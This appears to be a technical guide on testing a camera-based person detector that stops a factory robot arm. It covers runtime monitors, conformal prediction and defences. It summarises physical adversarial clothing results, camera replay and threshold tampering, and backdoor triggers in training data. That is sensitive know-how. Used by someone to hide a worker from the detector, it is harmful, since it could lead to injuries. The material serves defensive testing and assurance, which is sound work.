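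An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple one for a network that finds runways in images taken from landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges in every training image, and set limits that exclude the most extreme values. In use, the monitor rejects any image outside these limits.

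A network can still be right about an unusual image. New floor paint could trigger a monitor that flags unusual images without affecting the detection of workers. The detector could also miss a worker tying a shoe in an otherwise ordinary image, without the monitor flagging it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) warn that a monitor that recognises unusual inputs very well can give a false impression of safety. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it discards the network's wrong predictions.

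### Estimating errors from the conditions

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how likely the detector is to be wrong under the current conditions, without looking inside the network. In the method Gerber and colleagues describe, developers list factors that affect the image, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each. They run the detector on labelled images and record where it is wrong. A decision tree then sorts the images into groups with similar error rates, for instance "dry, daylight, closer than 15 metres". Finally, the developers count the errors in each group on fresh, representative data and calculate an upper limit for the error rate. In use, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's upper limit. A separate check, using GPS for example, can show whether a vehicle has left the area the system was designed for.

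The limit follows the same logic as the rule of three. A group with 10,000 independent images and no errors has a limit of about 0.09% at a confidence level of 99.99%. A limit of one in 4 million at that level would require about 37 million images in a single group.

Gerber and colleagues tested wrappers on simulated street scenes with pedestrians up to 25 metres away, drawing the weather from ten years of observations. They used about 1.2 million data points to build the groups, 400,000 to set the limits and another 400,000 for evaluation. A single decision tree had a Brier score of 0.122 and almost no overconfidence (less than one millionth). A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score of 0.119, but overconfidence accounted for 0.059 of it. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have picked the random forest, which more often underestimates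 the danger.

One drawback of the single tree is that its estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. For the factory, a more serious limitation is that some of the most useful factors describe the person, such as their distance and how much of their body is hidden. The simulator recorded these, but a real system doesn't have them for someone it has failed to detect. It can still use the light level or the amount of dust, but an estimate based only on those is the same for an upright worker and a crouching one.

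### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to adjust a finished detector so that its errors stay within a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extended the method to measures such as the share of objects missed. For a person detector, developers collect n calibration images that they did not use for training. For each possible threshold τ they calculate R(τ), the average share of people missed per image, and then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

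*n ÷ (n + 1) × R(τ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α*

The term 1 ÷ (n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everyone in the next image. The resulting guarantee is

*expected share of people missed in a new image ≤ α*

With 999 images of one worker each and a limit α of 1%, the rule becomes (misses + 1) ÷ 1,000 ≤ 0.01. The developers lower the threshold until the detector misses at most nine of the 999 workers.

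This method still requires a lot of data when the limit is very strict. To limit misses to one in 4 million encounters, the developers would need 3,999,999 calibration encounters without a miss. That is fewer than the 12 million from the rule of three only because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all possible calibration sets and new images, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that misses too many people. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) add in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that no method can give such a guarantee for every individual image without further assumptions. The nine permitted misses could therefore all be crouching workers.

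The guarantee also requires the calibration and operating data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. A factory that calibrates its detector by day and uses it at night violates this condition. Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on driving images with a permitted miss rate of 20%. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but caused 43–117 false alarms per image.

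In a second collection of images with fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept the miss rate at 18.8–19.4% in each, with 1.6–6.2 false alarms per image. To apply the right threshold, the system must identify the weather, and the team's camera-based estimators could not reliably identify fog.

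### When there is no box to score

A person detector gives a confidence score for each box it draws. If it draws no box around a worker, there is no score to indicate uncertainty, and the output looks the same as for an empty hall. This problem is specific to detection, since a network that classifies a whole image always gives an answer with a score.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues ran into this problem with railway signals in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023). They kept the detectors' confidence threshold fixed and enlarged the predicted boxes to cover enough of the real signals. For two of the three ready-made detectors, no enlargement could keep the error within the 10% limit, because some images with signals had no box to enlarge. The monitor in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) has a similar limitation. It checks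 the signs that the network has recognised, and the project relies on other measures, such as systematic test cases, for signs the network misses.

Lowering the confidence threshold helps when the network has produced at least a weak box for the person. But some misses can still go uncounted, depending on how developers measure them. One measure proposed by Andéol, Mossina and colleagues compares only the number of boxes with the number of real objects. If the network misses a worker and draws a box around a vehicle, the numbers match and no error is recorded. A safety test therefore has to check that a box is on the person.

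Some monitors assess the whole image, so they don't need a detection box. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the person detector's internal values with a summary of the same image from a second, general-purpose network. The monitor was trained on images where the detector had found everyone and images where it had missed somebody. It gives a warning when the two match poorly.

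*RailVQA* (2026) describes a general image-and-language model as a fallback for trains. In one test, the ordinary detector reported no objects in 20 consecutive frames, although a bicycle was lying on the track. The larger model identified the bicycle. This is weak evidence that the model can identify unexpected obstacles, because its instructions listed bicycles among the things the detector often overlooks.

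*Free-space maps.* A system can look for floor that is definitely empty and treat everything else as occupied, instead of searching for people. A worker in an unfamiliar suit hides part of the floor, so the arm stops even if no network recognises the worker as a person. The dangerous error with this method is mistaking a person for floor, for example someone in grey overalls lying on grey concrete. Boxes and vehicles also hide the floor, so the arm would often stop for them too, and the factory would lose much of the benefit of telling people from vehicles.

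A tracker keeps a record of people detected in earlier frames. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. In the factory cell, a tracker could treat a worker who has entered and not left as still present, which would prevent a restart when the worker kneels. It cannot help with someone the detector has never found, such as a worker who is already crouching when the system starts.

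Train systems can also check the detector against maps that show where signals should be. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tested a rule that stops the train if the network finds no signal at an expected position. This check doesn't work for person detectors, because no map shows where workers will be.

### How many misses do monitors catch?

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all test images. The safety gain is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the result. The residual hazard is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the result. The availability cost is the share where the network is right but the monitor rejects the result.

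They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in the training data. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating domain, one was the out-of-distribution monitor, and one checked for unusual values inside the network. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors (9.7% of all images) but also needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images.

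| Monitor | Errors or misses caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues: runways | 48% of images with an error | 39% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues: road users, laser scanner | 80% of frames with a miss | 50% |
| | 95% of frames with a miss | 76% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: people in photographs | Miss rate in accepted images falls from 35.7% to 15.5% | 5% |

The laser scanner results come from *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), whose monitor follows a detector's internal values over several frames, because misses often develop gradually as something moves in front of a person or vehicle. The test covered 6,019 frames from 150 drives. The detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 918 of the frames. At a setting that caught about 870 of these, the monitor also flagged about 3,870 of the 5,101 frames without such a miss. A comparable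 monitor that looked at single frames flagged about 4,170 of those 5,101 frames.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tried using the detector's own confidence as a warning signal, but it did worse than chance. They suspect that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one object usually gets a high score. This fits the problem of missing boxes, since the score for a clearly visible car doesn't indicate whether the detector missed a pedestrian.

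Zimmermann and colleagues report the most encouraging figures. In 2,693 everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of 10,777 people. In the images their monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, but still missed almost one person in six. The gain was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Three out-of-distribution monitors barely helped with the everyday photographs, raising the share only to 65.1–65.5%, which supports Guérin's warning.

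At ten frames per second, a false warning rate of 5% could mean up to 1,800 false warnings an hour. Many would come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate stops, but still far more than the one per shift that the example requirement allows.

### Testing the monitor

Testers have to assess the monitor together with its detector, because the monitor only has to catch that detector's misses. As with the detector, the final test needs data that was not used in development. Testers have to repeat the test whenever developers retrain the detector, since the new version may fail in situations the monitor does not recognise.

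The test conditions also need to vary widely. Dario and colleagues degraded their runway images with blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness. With a medium defocus blur, the out-of-distribution monitor let no errors through, but only because it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network handled correctly. With a medium frosted-glass effect, it caught only about one error in six.

Rare misses make the test much longer. Suppose a detector misses one encounter in 100,000, and the designers rely on a monitor to reduce the rate to one in 4 million. The monitor may then overlook at most 2.5% of the misses. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch all of 119 independent misses. At one miss in 100,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 12 million encounters, about as many as testing the complete system directly would take. Staging known difficult situations is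 faster, but it shows only that the monitor catches the kinds of misses testers already know about.

### What the machine does with a warning

Stopping is the simplest response to a warning and usually a safe one for a robot arm. Slowing down makes false warnings less disruptive, but it protects a worker the detector has missed only if the arm is then too slow to injure anyone it touches. The warning must also arrive in time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest running their monitor only on every few frames to save computing time. If it checked every fifth frame at ten frames per second, half a second would pass between checks, more than the 0.3 seconds that the example requirement allows.

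The system can also hand over control. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that handing control to the driver does not help when a car must brake faster than a driver can react. They describe a design that switches to a second, conventional control channel when a monitor detects a problem. Engineers build the monitor and the switch with traditional safety methods, so safety no longer depends on the AI.

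This works for a monitor with simple rules, such as one that checks the light level in the hall. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. Monitors that learn from examples, like those of Zimmermann and Yatbaz, have the same weaknesses as the detector. Yatbaz and colleagues describe theirs as an additional source of information and advise against relying on it alone.

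Once designers rely on a monitor to reach the required Performance Level, it becomes part of the safety function and needs its own evidence. Engineers have to test its response time and hardware, and show how often it fails to notice that the detector has missed a person. A failed monitor that reports no problems looks the same as a working one that has found none, so the system should regularly feed it images that must trigger a warning.

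A badly designed monitor can introduce a new danger. In the railway experiments of 2024, a checker meant to filter out false detections also rejected many correctly detected stop signals. If the train acts only on signals that pass the check, it can run past a real stop signal. The researchers therefore also tried exempting stop signals from the check. In the factory cell, a monitor should likewise be able to stop the arm but never cancel a stop request from the detector.

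## How is resistance to deliberate manipulation tested?

An attacker can choose the conditions under which a detector works worst, or create conditions that would never arise by chance. Testers therefore start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can access.

### Who might want to fool the detector?

Much of the research on fooling person detectors concerns surveillance cameras, where the person wearing a deceptive pattern benefits from going undetected. In the factory cell, the pattern endangers its wearer, because the robot arm may hit a person the cameras overlook. Someone who wants to injure a colleague would have to get the pattern onto the colleague's clothes, or manipulate the cameras or the network.

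| Attacker | Likely aim | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Halt production, perhaps for a ransom | Network connections, deliveries |
| Disgruntled employee | Injure someone or halt production | The hall, the cameras, sometimes the controls |
| Worker annoyed by false stops | Keep the arm moving | Clothes, cameras, sometimes the settings |
| Supplier, or an intruder at the supplier | Plant a weakness in every copy | Training data, network, updates |

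An annoyed worker who means no harm still has a motive to manipulate the detector and daily access to it. A visitor could also fool the detector unknowingly by wearing a deceptive print.

Causing a miss is harder than causing a needless stop, because the attacker has to suppress detection until it is too late for the arm to stop. A life-size photograph of a person on a passing vehicle may be enough to cause a needless stop, and frequent stops tempt workers to bypass the detector.

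### Entry points

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three goals of attacks: making the system give wrong results, making it unusable, and extracting confidential information. An attack that makes a person detector miss a worker has the first goal, and one that causes needless stops has the second. Stolen information matters here mainly because an attacker with a copy of the network can practise other attacks in private.

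The classification also covers what an attacker controls. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to the trained network, for instance by wearing a printed jacket. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data or the network itself. The attacker might also alter the source code of the training software. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity, but a threat model for the factory cell has to include them. For example, an intruder who raises the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 can make the detector miss people without any knowledge of neural networks.

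Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the results. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. At ten frames per second, an attacker who buys the same detector could submit that many in under two minutes, but one who can only watch whether the arm stops would need far longer.

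### Why small changes can defeat a network

Suppose a network calculated its score for a person by multiplying each value in the image by a weight and adding up the results:

*score = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ*

If an attacker changes every value in an image by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the detector's score, the score falls by ε × Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight of value i. Random noise of the same strength changes the score much less, because most of its effects cancel out. For n equally important values, the deliberate change is about √n times as effective as typical noise. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 values, so the factor is about 720. A detector that copes with noisy images can therefore still fail on a deliberately altered image that looks almost unchanged.

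Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often respond similarly to small changes. An attacker who knows the parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the score, then change the image so that the network gives a wrong result. Developers use the same kind of calculation in training to adjust the parameters to suit the images.

A printed pattern must work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, so attackers look for one that lowers the detection score across many simulated views. They can only change the printed surface, but they can use bold patterns because a brightly patterned jacket arouses little suspicion in a factory. Patterns designed for one network often work on others because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar distinctions.

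### What printed clothing achieved

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial most similar to the factory cell. The researchers mounted cameras 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors, and recorded ten videos of people in different kinds of clothing. They then measured the share of frames in which YOLOv5, a widely used detector, found the person.

| Movement | Ordinary clothes | Clothing pattern from 2022 | New pattern |
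|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 8% | 9% |
| Turning | 100% | 22% | 18% |
| Swinging the arms | 100% | 61% | 29% |
| Walking | 100% | 53% | 36% |
| Running | 100% | 49% | 16% |
| Sneaking | 100% | 17% | 8% |

The detector had no trouble detecting these people in ordinary clothes, so the patterns caused the misses. But the attacker designed the patterns with full knowledge of the network. Huang and colleagues also counted a detection as a failure if its confidence was 0.5 or lower, or if the box did not fit the person well enough. A robot arm that also stops for low-confidence or badly placed boxes would have stopped more often than these results suggest.

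Long runs of misses are more dangerous than scattered ones. In a simulated street scene, the median longest run for an older detector was about 11 frames. At ten frames per second, a worker walks about 1.8 metres in that time. Trackers did not reliably fill these gaps. With one common tracker, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, and with another from 8 to 47. With a tracker that follows a person's appearance without using the detector, it grew only from 6 frames to 8, but another system must first locate the person.

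The camera's position also affects how often an attack works. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the new pattern worked almost every time at the usual angles of surveillance cameras, but only about 57% of the time when the camera pointed nearly straight down, because the head and shoulders hid much of the print. Some older patterns that cover the whole garment still worked more than 75% of the time from that angle, so an overhead camera is only a partial defence.

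Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, designed a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. In physical trials, it hid the wearer in more than 90% of cases at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In tests on rendered images, its success fell with distance:

| Distance from the camera | New camouflage | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 96% | 17% |
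| 6 m | 93% | 30% |
| 9 m | 61% | 32% |

The random camouflage is an important control because it shows how many misses occurred without a deceptive design. At 3 metres, nearly a fifth of the misses might have happened anyway, compared with about half at 9 metres.

An attacker does not need access to the exact network being attacked. A pattern that Wang and colleagues designed for one detector, YOLOv8, succeeded 76% of the time against YOLOv5, 63% against the much newer YOLO26 and 97% against a detector of a different design. A factory that keeps its network secret can therefore still be vulnerable, especially if the developer started from a public network.

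These results supersede the early ones. Researchers published the first printable patch for hiding a person from a detector in 2019, and others put a pattern on a T-shirt in 2020. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the 2019 patch hid people 12.6% of the time, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. Repeating the patch across the whole outfit raised this to 62%. A developer who tests only the well-known 2019 patch could easily conclude that the detector is safe.

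*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still tested a small patch, a printed square of 24 by 24 centimetres. The patch was 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. It worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and best from the front. A ceiling camera rarely sees a worker's chest from so close, so the trial is more relevant to cameras on vehicles or on a robot arm. Each test condition had only 20 trials. Even if all 20 succeeded, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was above 86%.

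### Interference with the cameras

An attacker can also target the sensor instead of the scene. Paint on the lens or a strong lamp pointed at it can hide a worker, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the network. Testers can cover, dazzle and turn each camera during operation, and check whether the arm stops in time. This resembles fault injection, except that the tester looks for the most harmful change. A completely white image is easy to recognise as a fault, but a small bright spot that covers only the entrance to the cell may not trigger any alarm.

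Testers should also try replaying old images, which is harder to notice. If an intruder feeds the network a recording of the empty hall, every frame looks normal and the network correctly detects nobody in it. The connection that supplies the images has to provide the protection, for example by requiring a timestamp and digital signature on each image.

### Poisoned data and altered networks

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds falsely labelled training images that contain a trigger. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. In the factory cell, a trigger might be a particular sticker on a helmet. The detector could pass a test with 12 million encounters if nobody in the test wore that sticker.

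Cruder poisoning makes the network worse overall, so developers usually notice it in normal accuracy tests. The risk increases when developers keep retraining on images from the workplace, as Kurzidem and colleagues recommend for other good reasons. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems on data from normal operation, and an attacker who influences that data can teach them to accept a later attack.

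One way to check a finished network for a backdoor is to try to reconstruct its trigger, but this generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Another is to train a second network to recognise manipulated networks, which can require thousands of example networks. Vassilev and colleagues also report theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection could find.

Controlling the supply chain is more dependable than searching for a backdoor afterwards. Developers record where every batch of images came from and who labelled it. They also calculate a digital fingerprint of the final network, so an assessor can confirm that the factory runs the version that passed the tests. Fingerprints do not help if the supplier poisoned the network before anyone recorded one. An assessor can test the developer's checks by secretly planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training data and seeing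 whether the developer finds it.

### Designing a meaningful attack test

Calling a detector "resistant to attacks" means little without limits on the attacker, so a test plan specifies what the attacker has, knows and may do. For example, the attacker may have an identical detector for a month, know its parameters and print a shirt and trousers, but may not touch the cameras or the controls. A second test could allow the attacker only to buy a finished pattern and wear it. It is sensible to give the test attacker more knowledge than a real one is likely to have, because secret details of the detector can leak and a pattern developed on one detector can also work on another.

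In a test, the attacker must also know about the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and later 13 other defences, by designing attacks specifically against them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues showed the same problem with real clothes in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025). Two people wearing printed shirts and trousers turned in circles 4 metres from a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed them.

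| Defence | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against three versions at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Filtering busy image areas | 25% | 70% |
| Smoothing sharp changes in the image | 28% | 83% |
| Limiting unusually strong internal values | 95% | 98% |
| Searching for patches (NAPGuard) | 96% | 96% |

The three versions were the undefended detector, one with adversarial training and one that limits internal values. Clothes designed only against the adversarially trained version raised its miss rate to 77%. A developer who stopped after the first set of clothes would have reported 5%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, so each seems to come from only 128 frames. That is too few to rank defences with similar results, but enough to distinguish 5% from 65%.

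Digital tests are useful for finding promising attacks, but they can rank defences wrongly. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences. The one that did best on rendered images of the clothes designed against three versions came fifth with the real clothes, and the detector missed the wearers in 87.5% of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute its good digital result to unrealistic rendering.

As with ordinary misses, testers should count whole encounters instead of frames. Suppose the arm stops if the detector finds a person in any of three frames. If frames were independent, the detection rates in Huang and colleagues' trial, 36% for walking and 9% for standing, would mean missing about 27% and 76% of encounters respectively. But the pattern was designed to cause uninterrupted runs of misses, so independence is a particularly bad assumption. Volunteers should walk the full route towards a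 dummy arm, with a barrier in front of the real one, while testers record whether the stop signal arrives by the deadline. Each route also needs a control run in harmless patterned clothing.

### Why an attack has no failure rate

Pai's sum weights each input by how often it occurs, but how often an attack occurs depends on somebody's decision. An attack pattern may appear in no encounters for years and then in every encounter one worker has in a week. Attackers also react to defences, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

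Suppose an attack works in 65% of encounters. Level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the factory could tolerate one attempt in 650,000 hours, or about 74 years. Nobody can justify such a figure for how often people will try. Multiplying the 65% by a guessed attempt rate would produce a result that looks as dependable as a measured miss rate but is mostly opinion.

A test report should therefore give the worst result separately, together with the attacker budget. For example, it might state that an attacker with a month's access hid a walking person in 13 of 20 encounters. Such a result is only a lower limit on the weakness, because a better attacker might succeed more often. If the testers find no successful attack, they have shown only that their own methods failed. That is weaker evidence about manipulation than the same number of random trials without a miss would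 be about ordinary misses.

### Defences and their guarantees

In adversarial training, developers generate manipulated images during training and teach the network the correct answers for them. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with real clothes, this was the best single defence, even though the network had been trained only against faint pixel changes. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes a network less accurate on normal images. The adversarially trained network did slightly better than the undefended one in Zhang and colleagues' digital tests with random patterns, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that such networks are weaker on small objects, which would include distant workers.

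Patch detectors look for the deceptive pattern itself, and their results depend heavily on which patterns the testers use. In Huang and colleagues' tests, NAPGuard flagged 352 of 525 images with an earlier pattern but only one of 525 with the new one, whose joins between repeated sections are less visible. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) uses a better test design. It tests a patch detector on patterns from its training, on images with added natural noise, and on patterns it has never seen, which matter most for a safety component.

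The size of the patch also affects how well a defence works. Zhang and colleagues tested the defence that limits strong internal values against patches of increasing size. It helped at the usual size, but when the sides of the patch were one and a half times as long, an attack adapted to the defence did about as much damage as an attack on the undefended network. Defences can also do harm when nobody attacks. One that blanks out suspected patches reduced the detector's average precision on people wearing random patterns from 89% to 48%, so it might cause the detector to miss a worker in a checked shirt.

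Certified defences replace the search for attacks with a proof. *DetectorGuard* (2021) guarantees that, for certain people or objects, the system will either detect them or raise an alert, whatever pattern the attacker puts on a single patch of limited size, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. In the factory cell, an alert could stop the arm, so the worker would be safe either way. However, an attacker might trigger alerts to halt production.

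According to *ObjectSeeker* (2022), DetectorGuard's guarantee applied to only about 30% of the objects in one standard image collection and 10% in another, even when the patch covered just 1% of the image and lay far from the object. To extend the guarantee to more objects, ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of an image, each with a different part masked. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on that copy, and the detector may find the person there. The extra runs take more computing time, which matters when the stop signal is due within 0.3 seconds, and they create more chances of a false alarm.

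Clothing can easily exceed the size limit. In an image with a million pixels, a 1% patch has 10,000 pixels. If a nearby worker takes up 50,000 pixels and a printed shirt and trousers cover four-fifths of that, the print takes up 40,000 pixels. This is four times the limit, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives developers a common framework for such evidence. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. A developer might prove, for example, that darkening a particular image by up to 20% can never make the detector miss the worker. The series helps developers state precisely what they have proved, but leaves the pass mark and the choice of attacks to them. Vassilev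 and colleagues add that formal verification still takes a lot of computation, is hard to apply to large networks, and supports only some types of calculation.

Developers have to repeat the ordinary tests with their chosen defence switched on. A defence that stops every known pattern but raises the normal miss rate from one in 4 million encounters to one in 2 million would fail the example requirement.

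### Does protection against attackers also protect against bad weather?

In TÜV Nord's *How do you test AI?* (2022), an interview about self-driving cars, the security consultant Vasilios Danos says that systems well defended against deliberate manipulation will "also be immune to natural disruptions". If he is right, one set of tests could cover both manipulation and natural disruptions.

If a detector withstands the worst change within some range, it also withstands every milder change in that range, including those that occur naturally. For example, a detector that no printed jacket can fool will recognise people in ordinary jackets. But this holds only within the range of changes the developers defended against, and no such range includes everything that can happen in a factory. A detector protected against a small patch may still miss a worker who is crouching or standing in fog.

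Experiments offer at most partial support for the idea that adversarial training also helps against natural disturbances. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that its adversarially trained driving system coped better than one without such training with six natural disturbances, including snow, frost and low contrast. This suggests a benefit but doesn't show that the system is immune to them. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tested image classifiers on noise, blur and weather effects, and its own method came out 0.57% ahead. However, it compared adversarially trained networks only with each other, so the result provides little evidence about whether adversarial training itself helps.

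Researchers generally treat resistance to manipulation and robustness to natural disturbances separately. *AR2* (2025), which aims to make networks more robust to noise, blur and weather, describes separate tests and defences for each. The loss of accuracy on normal images and the weakness on small objects also count against Danos's claim, because they show that a defence can make a detector worse at detecting people when there is no attack. TÜV Nord's own interview mentions that pedestrian detectors have trouble with people in colourful hats, a natural weakness with no obvious link to any attack.

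Poor light and deliberate manipulation can together cause more missed detections than either does alone. In Huang and colleagues' simulated scenes, people in normal clothes went undetected in 6% of cases on a sunny day and 31% on a clear night. With one of the deceptive patterns, they went undetected in 35% and 67% of cases. Because an attacker would wait for dark, testers should repeat their strongest attacks in the worst light the operational design domain allows.

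### How likely are such attacks in a factory?

Sceptics argue that nobody would design a deceptive jacket when they could simply put tape over the camera. The cases Vassilev and colleagues collected fit this view. Analysts examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence and found 100 deliberate attempts to mislead it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. In the second half of 2020, an identity-checking service counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. Vassilev and colleagues also consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training.

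Others point out that only the first attacker has to do the difficult work of creating a pattern. After that, anyone can print it, and it often works against other networks too. A jacket printed with the pattern also leaves less evidence than a covered lens or a changed setting. Vassilev and colleagues themselves write that attacks on machine learning have steadily grown in sophistication and impact.

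Both sides rely on comparisons with other fields because there are no good figures for factories. The sceptics have the better argument about priorities. An annoyed worker will probably cover a camera or change a setting, and an intruder in the factory's computer network can disable the detector, so testers should try these first. A poisoned update from a supplier is less likely but could affect every factory that installs it, which justifies strict control of the data and the neural network file.

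Printed clothing deserves testing too, though less of it. A few days of trials with the best available patterns can show whether a single garment hides a worker from all the cameras at once. If it does, the factory cannot dismiss the result even if an attack seems unlikely, because a visitor might wear something similar by chance.

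## How can the rest of the system make up for the AI's weaknesses?

Designers cannot keep a neural network from ever missing a person, but they can decide how much a worker's safety depends on the network. It may be the only thing that stops the robot arm, one of several channels (separate routes from a sensor to the stop), or just a way to save time while a light barrier protects the workers. A second channel helps to the extent that it detects the people the first one misses.

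### Where the AI sits

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety. AI can be part of a safety function, as when the network in the factory cell triggers the stop. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a light barrier stops an arm whose movements a network plans. Developers can also use AI to help build a safety function, for instance to label training images.

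A development tool's errors can affect the detector in the factory, even though the tool itself is never used there. If a labelling network misses crouching workers, their labels are missing from both the training and the test images. The detector learns to treat these workers as background, and the test then counts its failures to detect them as correct results.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, sets out usage levels for the AI's role. The examples here apply these levels to the factory cell.

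| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, can decide automatically | A network triggers the stop |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, cannot decide automatically | A network reports dirty lenses to a technician |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A network labels training images for the detector |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A network labels images for the lens check |
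| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence | A network slows the arm early, so a light barrier has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no influence | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology with the existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but known additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

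The level and the class together determine what evidence the AI needs. At level D, or in Class I, the existing standards are enough. Class II technology at levels A1 to C also needs AI-specific evidence, such as tests for unfamiliar clothing. TR 5469 offers no acceptable route for Class III at these levels. It allows a network to keep learning during operation only at level D.

The scheme is less helpful on how much evidence is enough. For Class II, every level from A1 to C has the same entry, an "appropriate set of requirements", and engineers must derive these requirements from the risk. A lens check that supplements a daily inspection needs less testing than a network that is allowed to miss only one encounter in 4 million, but engineers have to work out how much less themselves.

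The factory-cell detector belongs at level A1 and, if its developers can find suitable methods for each property it needs, in Class II. TR 5469 gives the same classification to a similar device, a warehouse transport robot. The robot has cameras and a network that estimates distances, and ordinary software stops the motor if something is too close. The factory cell's task is harder because its network must also tell people from vehicles.

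### Five ways to add protection

| Design | Network misses it catches | Misses it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety sensor as the last barrier | Anyone the sensor can detect, whatever the network's error | None, if the sensor works without the network |
| Motion detection without AI, on the same cameras | Unfamiliar clothes and poses, if the person moves | People who keep still, dark or frozen images |
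| Several cameras with the same network | People hidden from one camera | Clothes and poses the network does not know |
| Different types of sensor | Darkness, glare, printed patterns | People behind an object that blocks both sensors |
| Different networks on the same cameras | Weaknesses of one particular network | Hidden people, poor images, gaps common to the training sets |

**A conventional last barrier.** A conventional barrier keeps the network out of the safety function only if it works without the network. Suppose a network slows the arm when someone approaches, and a laser scanner stops it when they come closer. At full speed, the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and the separation distance is the 2,230 millimetres calculated earlier. A slowed arm might stop in 0.1 seconds, which would reduce the distance to 1,750 millimetres. Setting the scanner to the shorter distance would make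 safety depend on the network again, because the arm will still be at full speed if the network fails to detect the worker.

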